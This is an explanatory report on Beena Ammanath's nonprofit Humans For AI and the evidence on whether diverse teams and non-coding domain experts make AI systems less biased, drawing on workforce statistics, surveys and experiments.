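# Beena Ammanath, Humans For AI and the case for diversity in AI work

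## Humans For AI: its founder, aims, programs and record

Humans For AI is a volunteer-run nonprofit in the United States that aims to bring more women, members of minorities and people without technical training into work on artificial intelligence (AI). Beena Ammanath, a computer scientist and business executive, founded it in 2017. She argues that AI work needs people who do not write code, and that diverse teams build less biased systems and better products. These three claims are independent of one another, and none depends on how well one small charity has done. But Ammanath tried to act on them through the charity, so its plans and programs are a good guide to what she has in mind.

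### Beena Ammanath

Ammanath worked with corporate databases before moving into AI. According to Sylvan's *Beena Ammanath* (2026), an IT History Society entry, she was vice president of innovation at GE Digital, General Electric's software arm, where she was responsible for shaping Predix, the company's platform for industrial data. By 2018, when Alameda County in California honored her for her work in technology, she was a global vice president at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), responsible for AI, data and innovation. She had left HPE by March 2020, according to the introduction to an AI Trends interview from that month, *Beena Ammanath Boosts Women and Diversity in Tech as AI Expands* (2020). The Motivational Speakers Agency says she took over the Global Deloitte AI Institute in 2020. In September 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte's profile of her, *Beena Ammanath*, listed her as the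 institute's executive director and as head of the firm's AI Academy and AI Incubator. Humans For AI has operated alongside these jobs and her writing of two business books, *Trustworthy AI* (2022) and *Zero Latency Leadership* (2023).

### Why she founded the group

Ammanath traces Humans For AI to a hiring problem. She had built several data and AI teams, and she told AI Trends that such teams tend to be "very monochromatic". She thought technology companies employed too few women, and that the shortage was worse in their data and AI teams. In *How AI Must Change to Foster Diversity in Tech*, an essay for the magazine *Disruption*, she recalls struggling to find women or people of color for the data science teams she was building.

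This is one manager's account. She gives no figures, such as how many posts she filled, and does not say who applied or where she looked. A manager may find few women to hire because few have learned the subject, because few apply, or because recruiters search in the wrong places, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Ammanath chose to teach people about AI, which should help most where few women have learned it and less where recruiters overlook those who have.

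She told the story differently in Experian's *Why the AI Industry Must Embrace Diversity*, a podcast from her HPE years. There she began with smartphones, which created jobs, such as app developer, that nobody had prepared women for. AI would create new jobs too, she said, and this time someone could train women and minorities for them early. The two accounts are compatible, but the one about hiring concerns unfilled jobs on data teams, while the one about new jobs concerns lawyers and accountants who stay in their professions and guide the AI products made for them. Most of Humans For AI's later plans follow the account about new jobs.

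### What she means by diversity, bias and AI literacy

An AI model learns from examples, called training data, rather than following rules that someone has written out. In the Experian podcast, Ammanath explained this with a program that recognized shoes in pictures. It could identify boots and flip-flops but not women's heels, because the two men who built it had not thought to include heels in the training data. She called this a "classic example" but did not say who the men were or when it happened, so it is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.

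Bias in an AI system means errors or outcomes that are systematically worse for one group of people than for another. A shoe program that misses heels is a mild example. Ammanath's essay gives a more serious one, software that screens résumés. If a company has mostly hired men and trains a model on its past decisions, the model learns which features distinguish the successful résumés. Some of those features, such as a sport, a school or a turn of phrase, will be more common among men. The model then ranks new applicants by the same features, so it favors men even if nobody instructed it to.

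A domain expert is someone who knows the field where people will use an AI system, such as a nurse, lawyer or accountant. Ammanath's example in the essay is predicting when a jet engine will fail. This takes knowledge of the engine's mechanical properties, which a person who only builds models is unlikely to have. AI literacy means understanding enough about what AI does to use it, question it and help specify it, without being able to build it. Ammanath told AI Trends that everyone in the workforce needs some AI literacy.

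Diversity is the hardest of Ammanath's terms to define because she uses it so broadly. It covers gender, race, profession, education, economic background, seniority and way of thinking. When the podcast's host, Mike Delgado, suggested a team with doctorates in mathematics, physics, biology and so on, she objected that this still wasn't diverse, since a team needs people at different levels. She also mentioned an actress she knew who was building a chatbot.

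The broad definition of diversity makes sense because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. But it is harder to apply than counting the women on a team, since there is no agreed way to count styles of thinking. Under this definition, five men from similar families could pass as diverse if one were a lawyer and another an actor. In practice, the group's stated aims mostly use the narrower sense of diversity, meaning women and minorities.

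### The BOLD plan

The group's early plan went by the acronym BOLD. The fullest account of it comes from Sukhadeve, in *Humans For AI*, an undated profile for the trade site Analytics Insight, written while Ammanath was at HPE. The letters stood for four aims:

- **Broaden** the supply of people from minorities who already work in technology and want to move into AI.
- Create an **open** community where anyone interested in AI can talk to experts and practitioners.
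- **Leverage** AI itself, by releasing free products that the community would build to increase diversity in the field.
- **Demystify** AI for beginners and non-technical people who want to know how it will affect their lives and jobs.

These aims serve rather different audiences. A programmer who wants to move into machine learning needs technical depth and contacts, while a bank clerk wondering how AI will affect the branch needs a plain explanation and may not want to change careers. The mission statement in Sukhadeve's profile is aimed more at people like the clerk. It describes women and minorities from banking, law, retail and manufacturing becoming product managers and product designers for AI in their own industries. Product managers decide what a product should do and for whom, and often write no code.

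By then, more than 70 volunteers had joined from startups, airlines, banks, retailers, manufacturers and security firms. Raman Grover was chief technology officer, Hessie Jones chief marketing officer, Sirisha Suri chief financial officer and Payel Chowdhury chief operating officer. The group was also working out how to write AI courses for high schools and for particular industries. Ammanath told Sukhadeve that nobody else was trying to fill this gap.

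The free products are the part of the plan with the least evidence of results. Sukhadeve's profile describes them only as a way to help keep women and minorities in technology careers. Ammanath mentioned none in the list of programs she gave AI Trends in 2020 or in her essay in *Disruption*. The essay does hint at how software might help, suggesting that AI could produce learning materials suited to different backgrounds, so that a nurse and an accountant would each learn the subject through their own work. That is a reasonable idea for a product, but there is no sign that the volunteers built it.

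### The programs

In the AI Trends interview, Ammanath described the group's work as of March 2020, some of it in the present tense and some in the future tense. Later accounts of the group tend to omit this distinction.

Ammanath reported that Humans For AI and the University of California, Berkeley had set up a foundation called the Alliance for Inclusive AI, which planned to give scholarships to women and minorities who wanted to study AI at the university. Evidence that any student received a scholarship is missing, as are the size of the awards and the amount of money behind them. Paris Peace Forum's *Alliance for Inclusive AI* (2021) describes a separate international project with the same name, by the organization Women at the Table, which works on prototypes for correcting gender and racial bias in automated decisions.

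Humans For AI announced a virtual conference for May 2020 that would teach AI by profession, with separate sessions for nurses, physical therapists, elementary school teachers and others. The format fits Ammanath's idea of AI literacy, since a nurse could learn about AI in nursing and skip the rest. Physical therapists are a slightly odd choice, because she had told Experian that AI would probably change their work less than most, as so much of it is done by hand. Whether the conference took place, and who attended, is unconfirmed.

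**Ambassadors and meetups.** Ammanath spoke in the present tense of ambassadors "all over the world" who organized local meetings. Some evidence supports her. Humans For AI has a group on the events site Meetup that invites people to join AI projects, make contacts and learn leadership and project management skills. MapQuest carries a machine-written summary of the organization's website that mentions certifications and chapters in America, Europe, Asia and Australia. This is weak evidence, since the summary can only repeat what the organization wrote about itself. A network of some sort very likely existed, but the number of ambassadors, how often they met and how many people attended are unreported.

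Humans For AI sent people who wanted to code to partner nonprofits that already taught women, girls and minorities, instead of trying to teach programming itself. This was a practical division of labor for a group of volunteers, and it left them free to concentrate on the roles that surround data scientists, such as designers, testers and project managers. It also makes results harder to attribute. If a woman learns to program with a partner and then finds a job in AI, both organizations could reasonably count her. Ammanath did not name the partners.

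In the *Disruption* essay, Ammanath writes that Humans For AI has launched an initiative in which college students teach AI fluency to high school students in underserved communities. She also lists events for women's groups. The group's early plan included courses for high schools, so at least part of that plan seems to have reached classrooms. The evidence is the founder's own account, and she does not say which schools or colleges took part or how many pupils.

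**Training for survivors of human trafficking.** The essay also describes a course at UC Berkeley in which Humans For AI gave AI training to young people who had survived trafficking. Ammanath counts it among the group's most meaningful experiences and writes about watching the students discover new possibilities for themselves. She describes this event more directly than any other on the list, as someone who was there, and there is no particular reason to doubt her account. But she doesn't say when the course took place, how many students attended or what they did afterward. An introduction to AI may well be worthwhile for people in that position even if they never work in the field. In that case, though, the course would do little to change the make-up of AI teams, which is a separate goal that needs its own evidence.

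### What the group has to show

The early profile included no numerical target. Humans For AI later adopted one, "1 million diverse humans in AI by 2025", and its online community page still displayed it in September 2026. The page does not show whether the group met the target.

It would be hard to tell whether Humans For AI had met its target. "In AI" could mean holding a job in the field, having taken a course, or having joined a mailing list. The community page follows the target with a line about skills, literacy, awareness, community and advocacy, which suggests one of the looser meanings. "Diverse humans" is also hard to apply, because diversity describes a group, and in Ammanath's wide sense almost anyone would add some difference to a team. Counting these people would require a rule for who qualifies, and the group has not published one on that page.

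Reaching a million people over the eight years from 2018 to 2025 would mean reaching 125,000 a year, or nearly 1,800 for each of 70 volunteers with jobs elsewhere. The number of volunteers may have grown, and a video can reach a large audience with little effort. But the volunteers could not have taught anything like a course at that rate, and if the group adopted the target after 2018, the yearly number would be higher.

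The interviews with Ammanath and profiles of Humans For AI consulted for this report don't include a count of the people it has reached. Its entry on the volunteering site Idealist describes its mission and causes but also gives no figures. These sources don't mention an evaluation of what participants learned or did afterwards, though one may exist without having been publicized. They therefore don't show whether the programs moved women or minorities into AI work, or how many.

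Humans For AI is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category in which donors can deduct their gifts, and Deloitte describes it that way in an article about Ammanath. GoFundMe's donation page, *Humans for Ai*, lists it as a public charity established in 2017, with a tax number and an address in Sunol, California. Its registration doesn't show how large it is, and no tax return for it has turned up, so its income and spending are unknown. It may still have filed returns. US rules also let charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less file a short electronic notice without accounts, and a volunteer group could easily fall within that limit. The GoFundMe page had no donations and nobody from the group had claimed it, which probably means only that the group raises its money elsewhere, if it raises much.

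The published material on Humans For AI also calls for care because much of it is the same text repeated in several places, and nearly all of it comes from the group or its founder. The GoFundMe page and Sukhadeve's profile, for example, both include the claim that AI will change how nurses, pilots, physical therapists, small business owners, investment bankers and farmers work, with the occupations in the same order. Websites that repeat a claim about the group are therefore often not independent sources. Ammanath's present role is also a little uncertain. Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, calls her founder and chief executive of the charity, while Deloitte's profile calls her only its founder.

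AI4ALL, a San Francisco nonprofit that also dates from 2017 and works to widen entry into AI, has a fuller public record. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ai4all*, which draws on the charity's tax returns, gives revenue of about $2.38 million for 2023, nearly all from grants and contributions. That year, more than 350 students completed one of its college programs, two of which ran with sixteen partner institutions, and its alumni community had about 1,800 members. AI4ALL has since narrowed its teaching to a single program, Ignite, in which, by its own description, college students build a portfolio project with industry mentors and prepare to apply for technical internships. AI4ALL's *Cultivating New Guidelines for Inclusive AI Education in Higher Ed* (Halmi, 2026) introduces a council, funded by Google.org, that helps university teachers bring responsible AI into their courses. The comparison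 is not quite fair to Humans For AI, which had volunteers rather than grants and wanted to reach working nurses and accountants as well as students. AI4ALL's figures also count students who finished a program, not those who went on to work in AI. Even so, at 350 graduates a year, reaching the target of a million people would take more than 2,800 years.

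## Getting women and people who do not code into AI work

The small size of Humans For AI would matter less if the argument behind it were sound, since a richer organization could act on the same argument. Ammanath set it out most fully in the Experian podcast:

1. New technologies create jobs that did not exist before. Smartphones created the iOS developer, who writes apps for Apple's phones.
2. If someone had foreseen those jobs and trained women and minorities for them, the technology industry would not lack women today.
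3. AI will create new jobs too. Many will suit domain experts, because an AI product for lawyers has to capture how lawyers think, and others will suit designers, testers and product managers.
4. Women and minorities should therefore learn about AI now, while staying in their own professions.

### The lesson from smartphones

Smartphones created jobs, and men took most of them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2020* (2019), which used LinkedIn profiles from 20 countries, put women at 13% of Android developers. But Ammanath made a much broader claim, that with earlier training "this whole issue around lack of women in tech would not have existed". App development is one occupation among many, and an equal split among app developers would not have changed women's share of engineering roles (15% in the same data) or cloud computing roles (12%).

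She also assumed that women with the right training get the jobs. But the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), written with LinkedIn, reports that women made up 35.5% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2017 and only 29.6% of those who entered jobs in these fields the next year. If both figures describe the same cohort, a woman who already had such a degree was about three quarters as likely as a man with one to take a job in these fields. Teaching more women to write apps in 2005 would probably have narrowed the gap in that job, but it's hard to believe it would have closed the gap across the industry.

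Her point about timing is stronger. A new occupation has fewer senior men and fewer settled hiring habits, so a push at the start may achieve more than the same push later. The numbers partly fit this. Data and AI was the newest technical field the World Economic Forum measured in 2019, and its share of women, at 26%, was already well above those of engineering and cloud computing.

### Describing the problem instead of writing the code

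Ammanath told the podcast's host that humans might not program for much longer. Instead, people like him would describe a problem and AI would write the program. For this reason, she told her 14-year-old son, who took no programming classes, to concentrate on concepts.

This was a good forecast for a remark made before March 2020. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs from a user's description of the task, now do much of what she predicted, and some of their users work outside the software industry. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists that the AI company Anthropic ran in February and March 2026. Respondents with typically male names had adopted coding agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names.

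These social scientists are domain experts in Ammanath's sense, though many of them probably already knew some programming. So Ammanath was largely right about who would write the code. It is much less clear whether the work of directing it has passed to people who never learned to program. The difference between men and women suggests that easier tools alone won't bring women into AI work.

Employers still ask for technical skills. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, US job postings that listed AI skills mentioned the programming language Python 258,674 times in 2025, roughly a quarter of all such postings and nearly 30% more than the year before. Project management was also among the ten most common specialized skills, with 149,865 mentions, so there is demand for people who organize AI work. But many of those project managers will also need to code, since one posting can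 list several skills.

Ammanath's own hiring was mixed in the same way. Her ideal team had data scientists at different levels, data engineers, testers and user experience designers, and she also wanted storytellers and people who understood the business. But when the host asked what she looked for in applicants to a data science team, she said it was "a given" that anyone she interviewed could already code very well, though she may have screened designers differently.

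The argument for involving domain experts applies no matter who writes the code. A lawyer friend of Ammanath's complained that an app for lawyers didn't match how he worked. She said that computer scientists at the time would interview a lawyer and then build the product on their own. She expected professionals to be directing the design within five or ten years. AI that can write code makes this more plausible, because knowing what to ask for becomes a larger part of the job. But companies may not create jobs for these professionals, since they could continue to rely on brief interviews with them.

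### Whether newcomers got the new jobs

AI has created jobs for young people, but mostly for those with technical skills. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports that "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job title among entry-level workers on LinkedIn, which added 639,000 AI-related US job postings between 2023 and 2025. The job requires technical training, so its growth does little to help young workers who lack that training.

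Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reports that young women have also been losing ground to young men in the wider US job market, and that AI is not the main reason.

People who change careers are closer to what Ammanath had in mind, and the evidence on them is more encouraging, though rather old. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2021* (2021), LinkedIn scored the similarity between the skills in a person's old and new jobs out of 100. About 48% of both the men and the women who moved into data and AI came from jobs that scored below 40, so the field was fairly open to outsiders, and equally open to women and men among them. In product development, where the early Humans For AI plan hoped to place people from banking and law, only 18% of men and 15% of women had made a change that large.

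Formal education is a bigger barrier for some of her audience than for others. According to the trade site CIO Dive, LinkedIn's 2026 research found that 91% of AI jobs went to people with at least a bachelor's degree, and the share was above 95% for the best-paid positions. Most lawyers and accountants have a degree, but many bank clerks don't.

Data annotation, the labeling of training data, is the clearest example of a new AI job for people who don't code. Women hold about half of these jobs, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). The median listed pay is $51,000, compared with $223,000 for a "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories. Men took 82% of those technical staff jobs in 2025. HRD's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* adds that annotation needs less specialized education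 and often means hourly, remote project work, which can suit people who also care for relatives. Ammanath wanted women to shape AI products, but annotators have little chance to do so because they label data to someone else's specification.

Her advice to stay in one's own profession also carries a risk, because AI may shrink that profession. Grayling (2026), in *Is AI changing the path to gender parity?*, cites an International Labour Organization estimate that generative AI could affect about 29% of jobs in female-dominated occupations, compared with 16% in male-dominated ones. Of the roughly 6 million US workers who would find it hardest to recover from losing a job to AI, 86% are women, mostly in clerical and administrative work. Some AI literacy might help a secretary in that position find another job, but it would not save the current one. This is a reason to start training early, as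 Ammanath wanted, and for some people to train for a different occupation.

### Women's share of AI jobs

Deloitte's *She's leading the way to trustworthy AI*, a profile of Ammanath, reports that women hold only 26% of data and AI positions, a figure from the World Economic Forum's 2019 data for 20 countries. Later figures range from 26% to 39%, mainly because they count different things. For example, Revelio Labs' *The AI Boom Is Here, but Where Are the Women?* (2024) uses a broad definition that includes data analysts, while Carrier Management (2026) reports LinkedIn's count for companies that specialize in AI.

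| Women's share | Who is in the count | Place and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | People in data and AI roles | 20 countries, 2019 | World Economic Forum |
| 32.4% | People in data and AI roles | 20 countries, 2021 | World Economic Forum |
| 39% | People in data, analytics and AI roles | US, 2024 | Revelio Labs |
| 29.4% | People who list AI engineering skills | 75 countries, 2025 | World Economic Forum |
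| 34.3% | AI talent on LinkedIn | US, 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| 26% | New hires into AI roles | US, 2025 | Axios |
| 27% | People in AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | Carrier Management |

The jump from 26% between the first two rows almost certainly came from a change in how LinkedIn counted, not from rapid progress, because the World Economic Forum's 2021 report also put the share slightly below its February 2018 level.

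The better evidence on trends is mixed. Among people who list AI engineering skills, women's share rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025. Some women seem to have these skills without listing them, since their share reached 37.7% when LinkedIn also counted skills it could infer from the rest of a profile. But Stanford HAI found that the balance of men and women in AI talent had stayed mostly flat since 2016 across the countries it measured, and Revelio Labs found that women's share of its broader group fell three percentage points over a decade. So more women are learning AI skills, but their share of the people doing AI work has not risen to match.

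The figure for new hires is the most worrying. Women took 26% of new US jobs in AI in 2025 and half of those in other fields. If LinkedIn counted hires and talent in the same way, hiring at this rate would gradually lower women's share of AI talent from 34.3%. The definitions may well differ, so the hiring figure is a warning sign but can't be used to predict a decline.

These figures cannot show whether Ammanath's hope for domain experts is being met. A nurse who spends a day a week helping to design a hospital's AI system would still be listed as a nurse on LinkedIn, and so would not appear in the table. Such work could become more common without changing the count of AI jobs.

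### Women who leave, and women nobody hires

The main objection to Ammanath's plan is that training achieves little if employers don't hire the women who are trained, or if those women soon leave. There is evidence of both problems. In the 2019 data, women were 25% of data scientists but 31% of the people in other occupations who had the relevant skills, so employers could have hired more women without any new training. But hiring in proportion to that pool would have raised women's share only to 31%, and going further would have required more women with the skills.

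Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies responsible AI, argues that a shortage of candidates cannot explain why minority workers quit the field after entering it. It cites a study of the US technology industry in which 37% of people who had left voluntarily gave unfairness as the main reason. Revelio Labs found that women were also promoted more slowly, spending an average of 27 months in junior data and AI roles, three months longer than men.

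*Women in AI*, a 2021 study by Ammanath's institute at Deloitte, combined a survey of 200 people working in AI with interviews of 12 women executives. A quarter of the survey respondents were men, according to Amazon, whose cloud computing arm, AWS, co-sponsored the study.

The survey results appear in AI Business' *Women make up just 26 percent of AI workforce in the US*. The 26 percent in the headline is the World Economic Forum's figure for 20 countries, not a US figure. Of the women surveyed, 57% had left an employer because of discrimination, and 68% had found gender stereotypes an obstacle in their careers. Among all respondents, 71% thought more women would bring perspectives the industry needs, and 63% agreed that AI models would always produce biased results as long as men dominated the field.

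The answers about discrimination deserve some weight because they are reports of experience. If every respondent who wasn't a man was a woman, about 85 of 150 women had left an employer for this reason. That is too many to dismiss, but it isn't a reliable rate for the whole field. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to answer such a survey. A survey of people working in AI also misses women who have left the field, which biases the rate downward.

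The 63% figure measures how many respondents held a belief about biased AI, which they could hold without having compared systems built by different teams. It also does not represent the balance of opinion in the field, because women outnumbered men by about three to one in the survey. The 12 interviews offer some support for starting early, since many of the executives credited a mentor, a parent in science or an engineering camp. But the interviews did not include women who had the same help and left the field.

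*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a less dramatic result from a larger survey, with 796 complete responses from people in AI collected between November 2023 and March 2024. About 19% had thought of leaving their employer over diversity issues at least several times a year, while 66% never had. Women made up 61% of the sample, and the team recruited heavily through groups for minorities in AI, so one might have expected more discontent. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because thinking about leaving a current employer is not the same as ever having left one. Almost half the respondents, 384 people, reported slights connected with belonging to an underrepresented group, a problem that training alone won't fix.

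### Domain experts and rogue AI

Ammanath also said in the podcast that people fear AI will "go rogue" partly because the experts who know which guardrails a profession needs are not building the software. In her *Disruption* essay, she called bias and unreliability the real challenge, rather than machines taking over the world. Domain experts can help prevent one kind of failure. For example, a nurse can say which doses a hospital's system should never suggest, and a programmer may not know to ask. But the fear of rogue AI is usually about a system that gets around the limits its makers have set, and a nurse's better list of limits would not stop it. Ammanath's best reply would be that such a system is seriously unreliable, so her warning about unreliability covers this danger without any talk of a takeover. She could add that security specialists are domain experts too, and that they should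 check whether the limits hold. That is fair, but most such specialists can code, so it does little for her case that AI work needs people who can't.

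## Whether diverse teams build less biased AI

In 2020 Ammanath told AI Trends that builders' biases end up in the AI systems they build, and that more diversity was "the only solution". In her 2024 *Disruption* essay, she made the weaker claim that diverse perspectives help a team catch biases early and reduce them. She also proposed other remedies, asking companies to regulate themselves and teach their staff about ethics, and governments to write guidelines.

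The strong claim, that only diverse teams can build less biased AI, is hard to defend because better training data also reduces bias. The weaker claim, that diverse teams help, depends on three premises. Builders' blind spots must enter the system through the data they choose, the labels they use or the tests they run. People must be more likely to notice a failure when it affects their own group. And a team member who notices a fault must be able to get it fixed.

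### The shoe recognizer

High overall accuracy can hide a fault like the one in Ammanath's shoe program, which missed women's heels. In an invented example, the two men who built the program test it on 1,000 pictures of shoes, 50 of which show heels. It misses 45 of the heels and 19 of the other 950 shoes. The program is right 93.6% of the time overall and recognizes 98% of the other shoes, but it recognizes only 10% of the heels.

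Subgroup testing means measuring a system's errors separately for each group of people or type of case. It would expose this fault immediately, whoever ran it, since two men who sorted the results by type of shoe would get the same 10% as two women. Even without sorting, anyone who looked through the 64 errors would see that most involved heels.

Ammanath could reasonably reply that men who forgot heels when they collected the training data would probably forget them in the test too. Leaving the 50 heels out of the test makes it worse but raises the program's score to 98%, or 931 of 950 pictures. Somebody has to think of heels before anyone can test for them, and a woman is probably more likely to. But a team could also find them in a shoe shop's catalog, and any team can use a standard checklist to remember to test for sex, age and skin color. A diverse team should help most with the groups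 and uses that nobody has put on a list.

The origin of the two men is unclear, but the story may come from Quick, Draw!, a Google game in which players had 20 seconds to draw an object while a program guessed what it was. Jana and Lovejoy (2017), in *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset*, report that most of more than 115,000 shoe drawings by players showed a single style that resembled a sneaker, and that the program learned to recognize only that style as a shoe.

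If this was the source, the retelling changed the cause of the narrow data from the players' drawings to two programmers' idea of a shoe. Twenty million people in 100 nations had played the game, so even a large and fairly varied crowd can produce lopsided data. Google's staff found the gap by analyzing the drawings. Jana and Lovejoy recommend examining subgroups of a dataset, then adding examples or changing how much each one counts.

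### Biased records

Ammanath's other example, résumé screening, can involve bias even when no data is missing. The company's records may accurately show whom it hired, but the hiring itself was biased. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, mention a real case, a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after it turned out to systematically favor male candidates.

A team of women who trained a model on the same records, with the same instructions, would get much the same result. Diversity could still help if someone on the team asked whether the company's past decisions were worth copying. The team might then train the model to predict job performance instead, although the company would have that data only for people it had hired. Any competent team, diverse or not, could also submit pairs of résumés that differed only in gender and compare the scores.

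### The people who label the data

Developers train and test language models using judgments from raters, people who mark texts as toxic or harmless, for example, or choose the better of two answers. A rater's blind spots can therefore affect a model, just as a programmer's can.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper about training models on human preferences, reviews some evidence that raters' backgrounds matter. Sap and colleagues found that raters' identities and beliefs influenced which texts they labeled toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models disproportionately reflected the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The paper adds that the same person may judge differently under different working conditions, and a more diverse pool of raters would not change that.

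The effect seems to depend on the subject. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), it appears strongest when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic content, and some studies find no relevant effect. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters made about 23,000 judgments about how to act in various situations, and their inclination to choose actions showing a particular trait was consistent across nationalities, ages and genders. This fits the pattern, because the questions tested general dispositions, which gave less reason to expect groups to differ.

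Researchers have also asked whose judgments the models resemble, which matters when developers use a model as a rater. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human raters on four tasks. The models' agreement with people depended more on how much the people disagreed with one another than on demographic differences.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for content moderation. It found demographic mismatches across models and tasks, and the mismatches differed between models. On one dataset, a small Llama model was closer to raters aged 30 to 50 and to those from the Indian cultural sphere, while a small Qwen model was closer to raters aged 18 to 30 and to those from Arab cultures. Both models were closer to men.

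Hiring a more diverse set of raters may also achieve nothing if the developer then takes a majority vote. Suppose ten people rate a remark about deafness, and only the two deaf raters find it insulting. The remark is labeled harmless, as it would have been without them, and the result would be the same if four of the ten were deaf and found it insulting. One alternative is "jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues that keeps dissenting judgments instead of merging them into a single label.

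### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of whether diverse builders write less biased code. The researchers asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's scores on a standardized math test from details on a job application. Each engineer applied their program to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers.

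The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- training data with realistic gaps in who was included
- training data without those gaps
- the data with gaps, plus a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the data with gaps, plus the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for them

In their public registry entry, filed about two weeks after the experiment's listed start date, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the gaps as a bias against women. To check for discrimination, the researchers also changed the gender on otherwise identical applications and compared the predictions.

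Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers who had it working harder and responding more to incentives. The simple reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias. But most engineers didn't follow its advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

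The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also found no such evidence for engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test of associations between gender and careers. This counts against Ammanath's claim, because the gaps in the data disadvantaged women and the women in the experiment did not seem any better at correcting for them. VentureBeat misinterpreted the result and had to correct its headline and article.

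The experiment is weaker evidence about race than about gender. About 116 of the engineers (29%) were women, but only about 20 (5%) were Black or Latino, or about five in each condition. The four-page paper gives no effect sizes or margins of error for these comparisons, so the women's programs may have been slightly less biased without the experiment detecting it.

People who work in AI seem to agree that data matters more than the make-up of the team. Malik and colleagues surveyed 61 of them in late 2024. Of these, 87% thought diverse data reduces bias in AI, 67% thought diverse teams do, and 10% thought such teams make little or no difference to a system's ethics. These are opinions rather than measurements, as is the Deloitte survey's finding that 63% expected biased results from a male-dominated field. In the Malik survey, belief in diverse teams was more common than auditing datasets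 for bias, a fairly basic check that only 41% said their organizations performed.

### Why mixed pairs can be more accurate

Cowgill and colleagues also found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors. This pattern was clearest for gender, with two men more likely to make similar errors. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore worked better than averaging two men's, even though neither sex was less biased individually.

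Averaging two engineers' errors reduces their variance, a measure of how widely they scatter, more when the errors are less correlated. If each engineer's errors have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 2*r*)/4, or (1 + *r*)/2. If *r* is 0.8 for two men, averaging lowers the variance to 0.9. If *r* is 0.4 for a man and a woman, it falls to 0.7. The reduction is three times as large for the mixed pair, even though each engineer is equally accurate. These correlations are invented to show the effect, and the real gain could be much smaller.

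Averaging two programs' predictions makes them more accurate, but not necessarily less biased. If both programs predict women's scores five points too low, so does their average. If one is five points too low and the other three, the average is four points too low, which is better than the first program but worse than the second. Averaging cancels bias only when the two programs are biased in opposite directions.

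It also requires two people to build separate models, whereas most teams build one together. A company could get some of the same benefit from two men who used different methods or data. If two engineers give the work to the same coding agent, their errors may be similar whoever they are, which would shrink the advantage of a mixed pair. The engineers in the 2020 experiment wrote their programs before such tools existed.

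### Discussion within a team

The engineers in the experiment worked alone and each program was scored separately, so the experiment couldn't measure how teammates influence each other's work. In a real team, a woman might write code much like a man's and still ask a question in a meeting that changes the project.

De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) offer some evidence in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* that diverse teams can build less biased AI. They interviewed 25 people from four AI projects, including a sign-language translator, at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. Having a deaf colleague made one team reconsider the design of its product, and one participant said it "completely changed the way we worked". Another said a team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had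 failed to represent them.

The example of the deaf colleague supports Ammanath's case well, especially her wide definition of diversity, because someone who signs every day is both a domain expert on a sign-language project and a member of the group the product serves. It is weaker evidence that a deaf engineer would improve, for example, a model that predicts equipment failures.

The study did not measure errors in the products or compare the products with those of less diverse teams, so the interviews can't show how much less biased they became. The interviewers knew the participants' identities and asked them how diversity affected the handling of bias. No participant reported conflict, although other research on diverse software teams has found some. The study's researchers acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers.

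De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, list a homogeneous team as one of six warning signs of bias. Their evidence also comes from 25 professionals on what appear to be the same four projects, so it adds little independent support. The other warning signs include unbalanced datasets, inadequate metrics and improvised testing, all of which a team can address without changing its members.

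### Who notices a failure

People seem more likely to notice bias against their own group, but they don't notice it reliably. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar showed 769 people a prototype that classified facial expressions, along with examples of its training data. In one version, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. In another, every face was white. Most participants noticed no bias in either case.

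For the last of three experiments, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Belonging to the affected group seems to have helped people notice an unflattering portrayal more than an absence, which fits poorly with the shoe story, where the problem was that heels were missing.

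The participants were members of the public, and engineers who work with training data might do better. Still, people paid much more attention when they saw the system make more mistakes with one race than with the other. That is another reason to run subgroup tests and show everyone the results, rather than rely on someone to spot a gap in the data.

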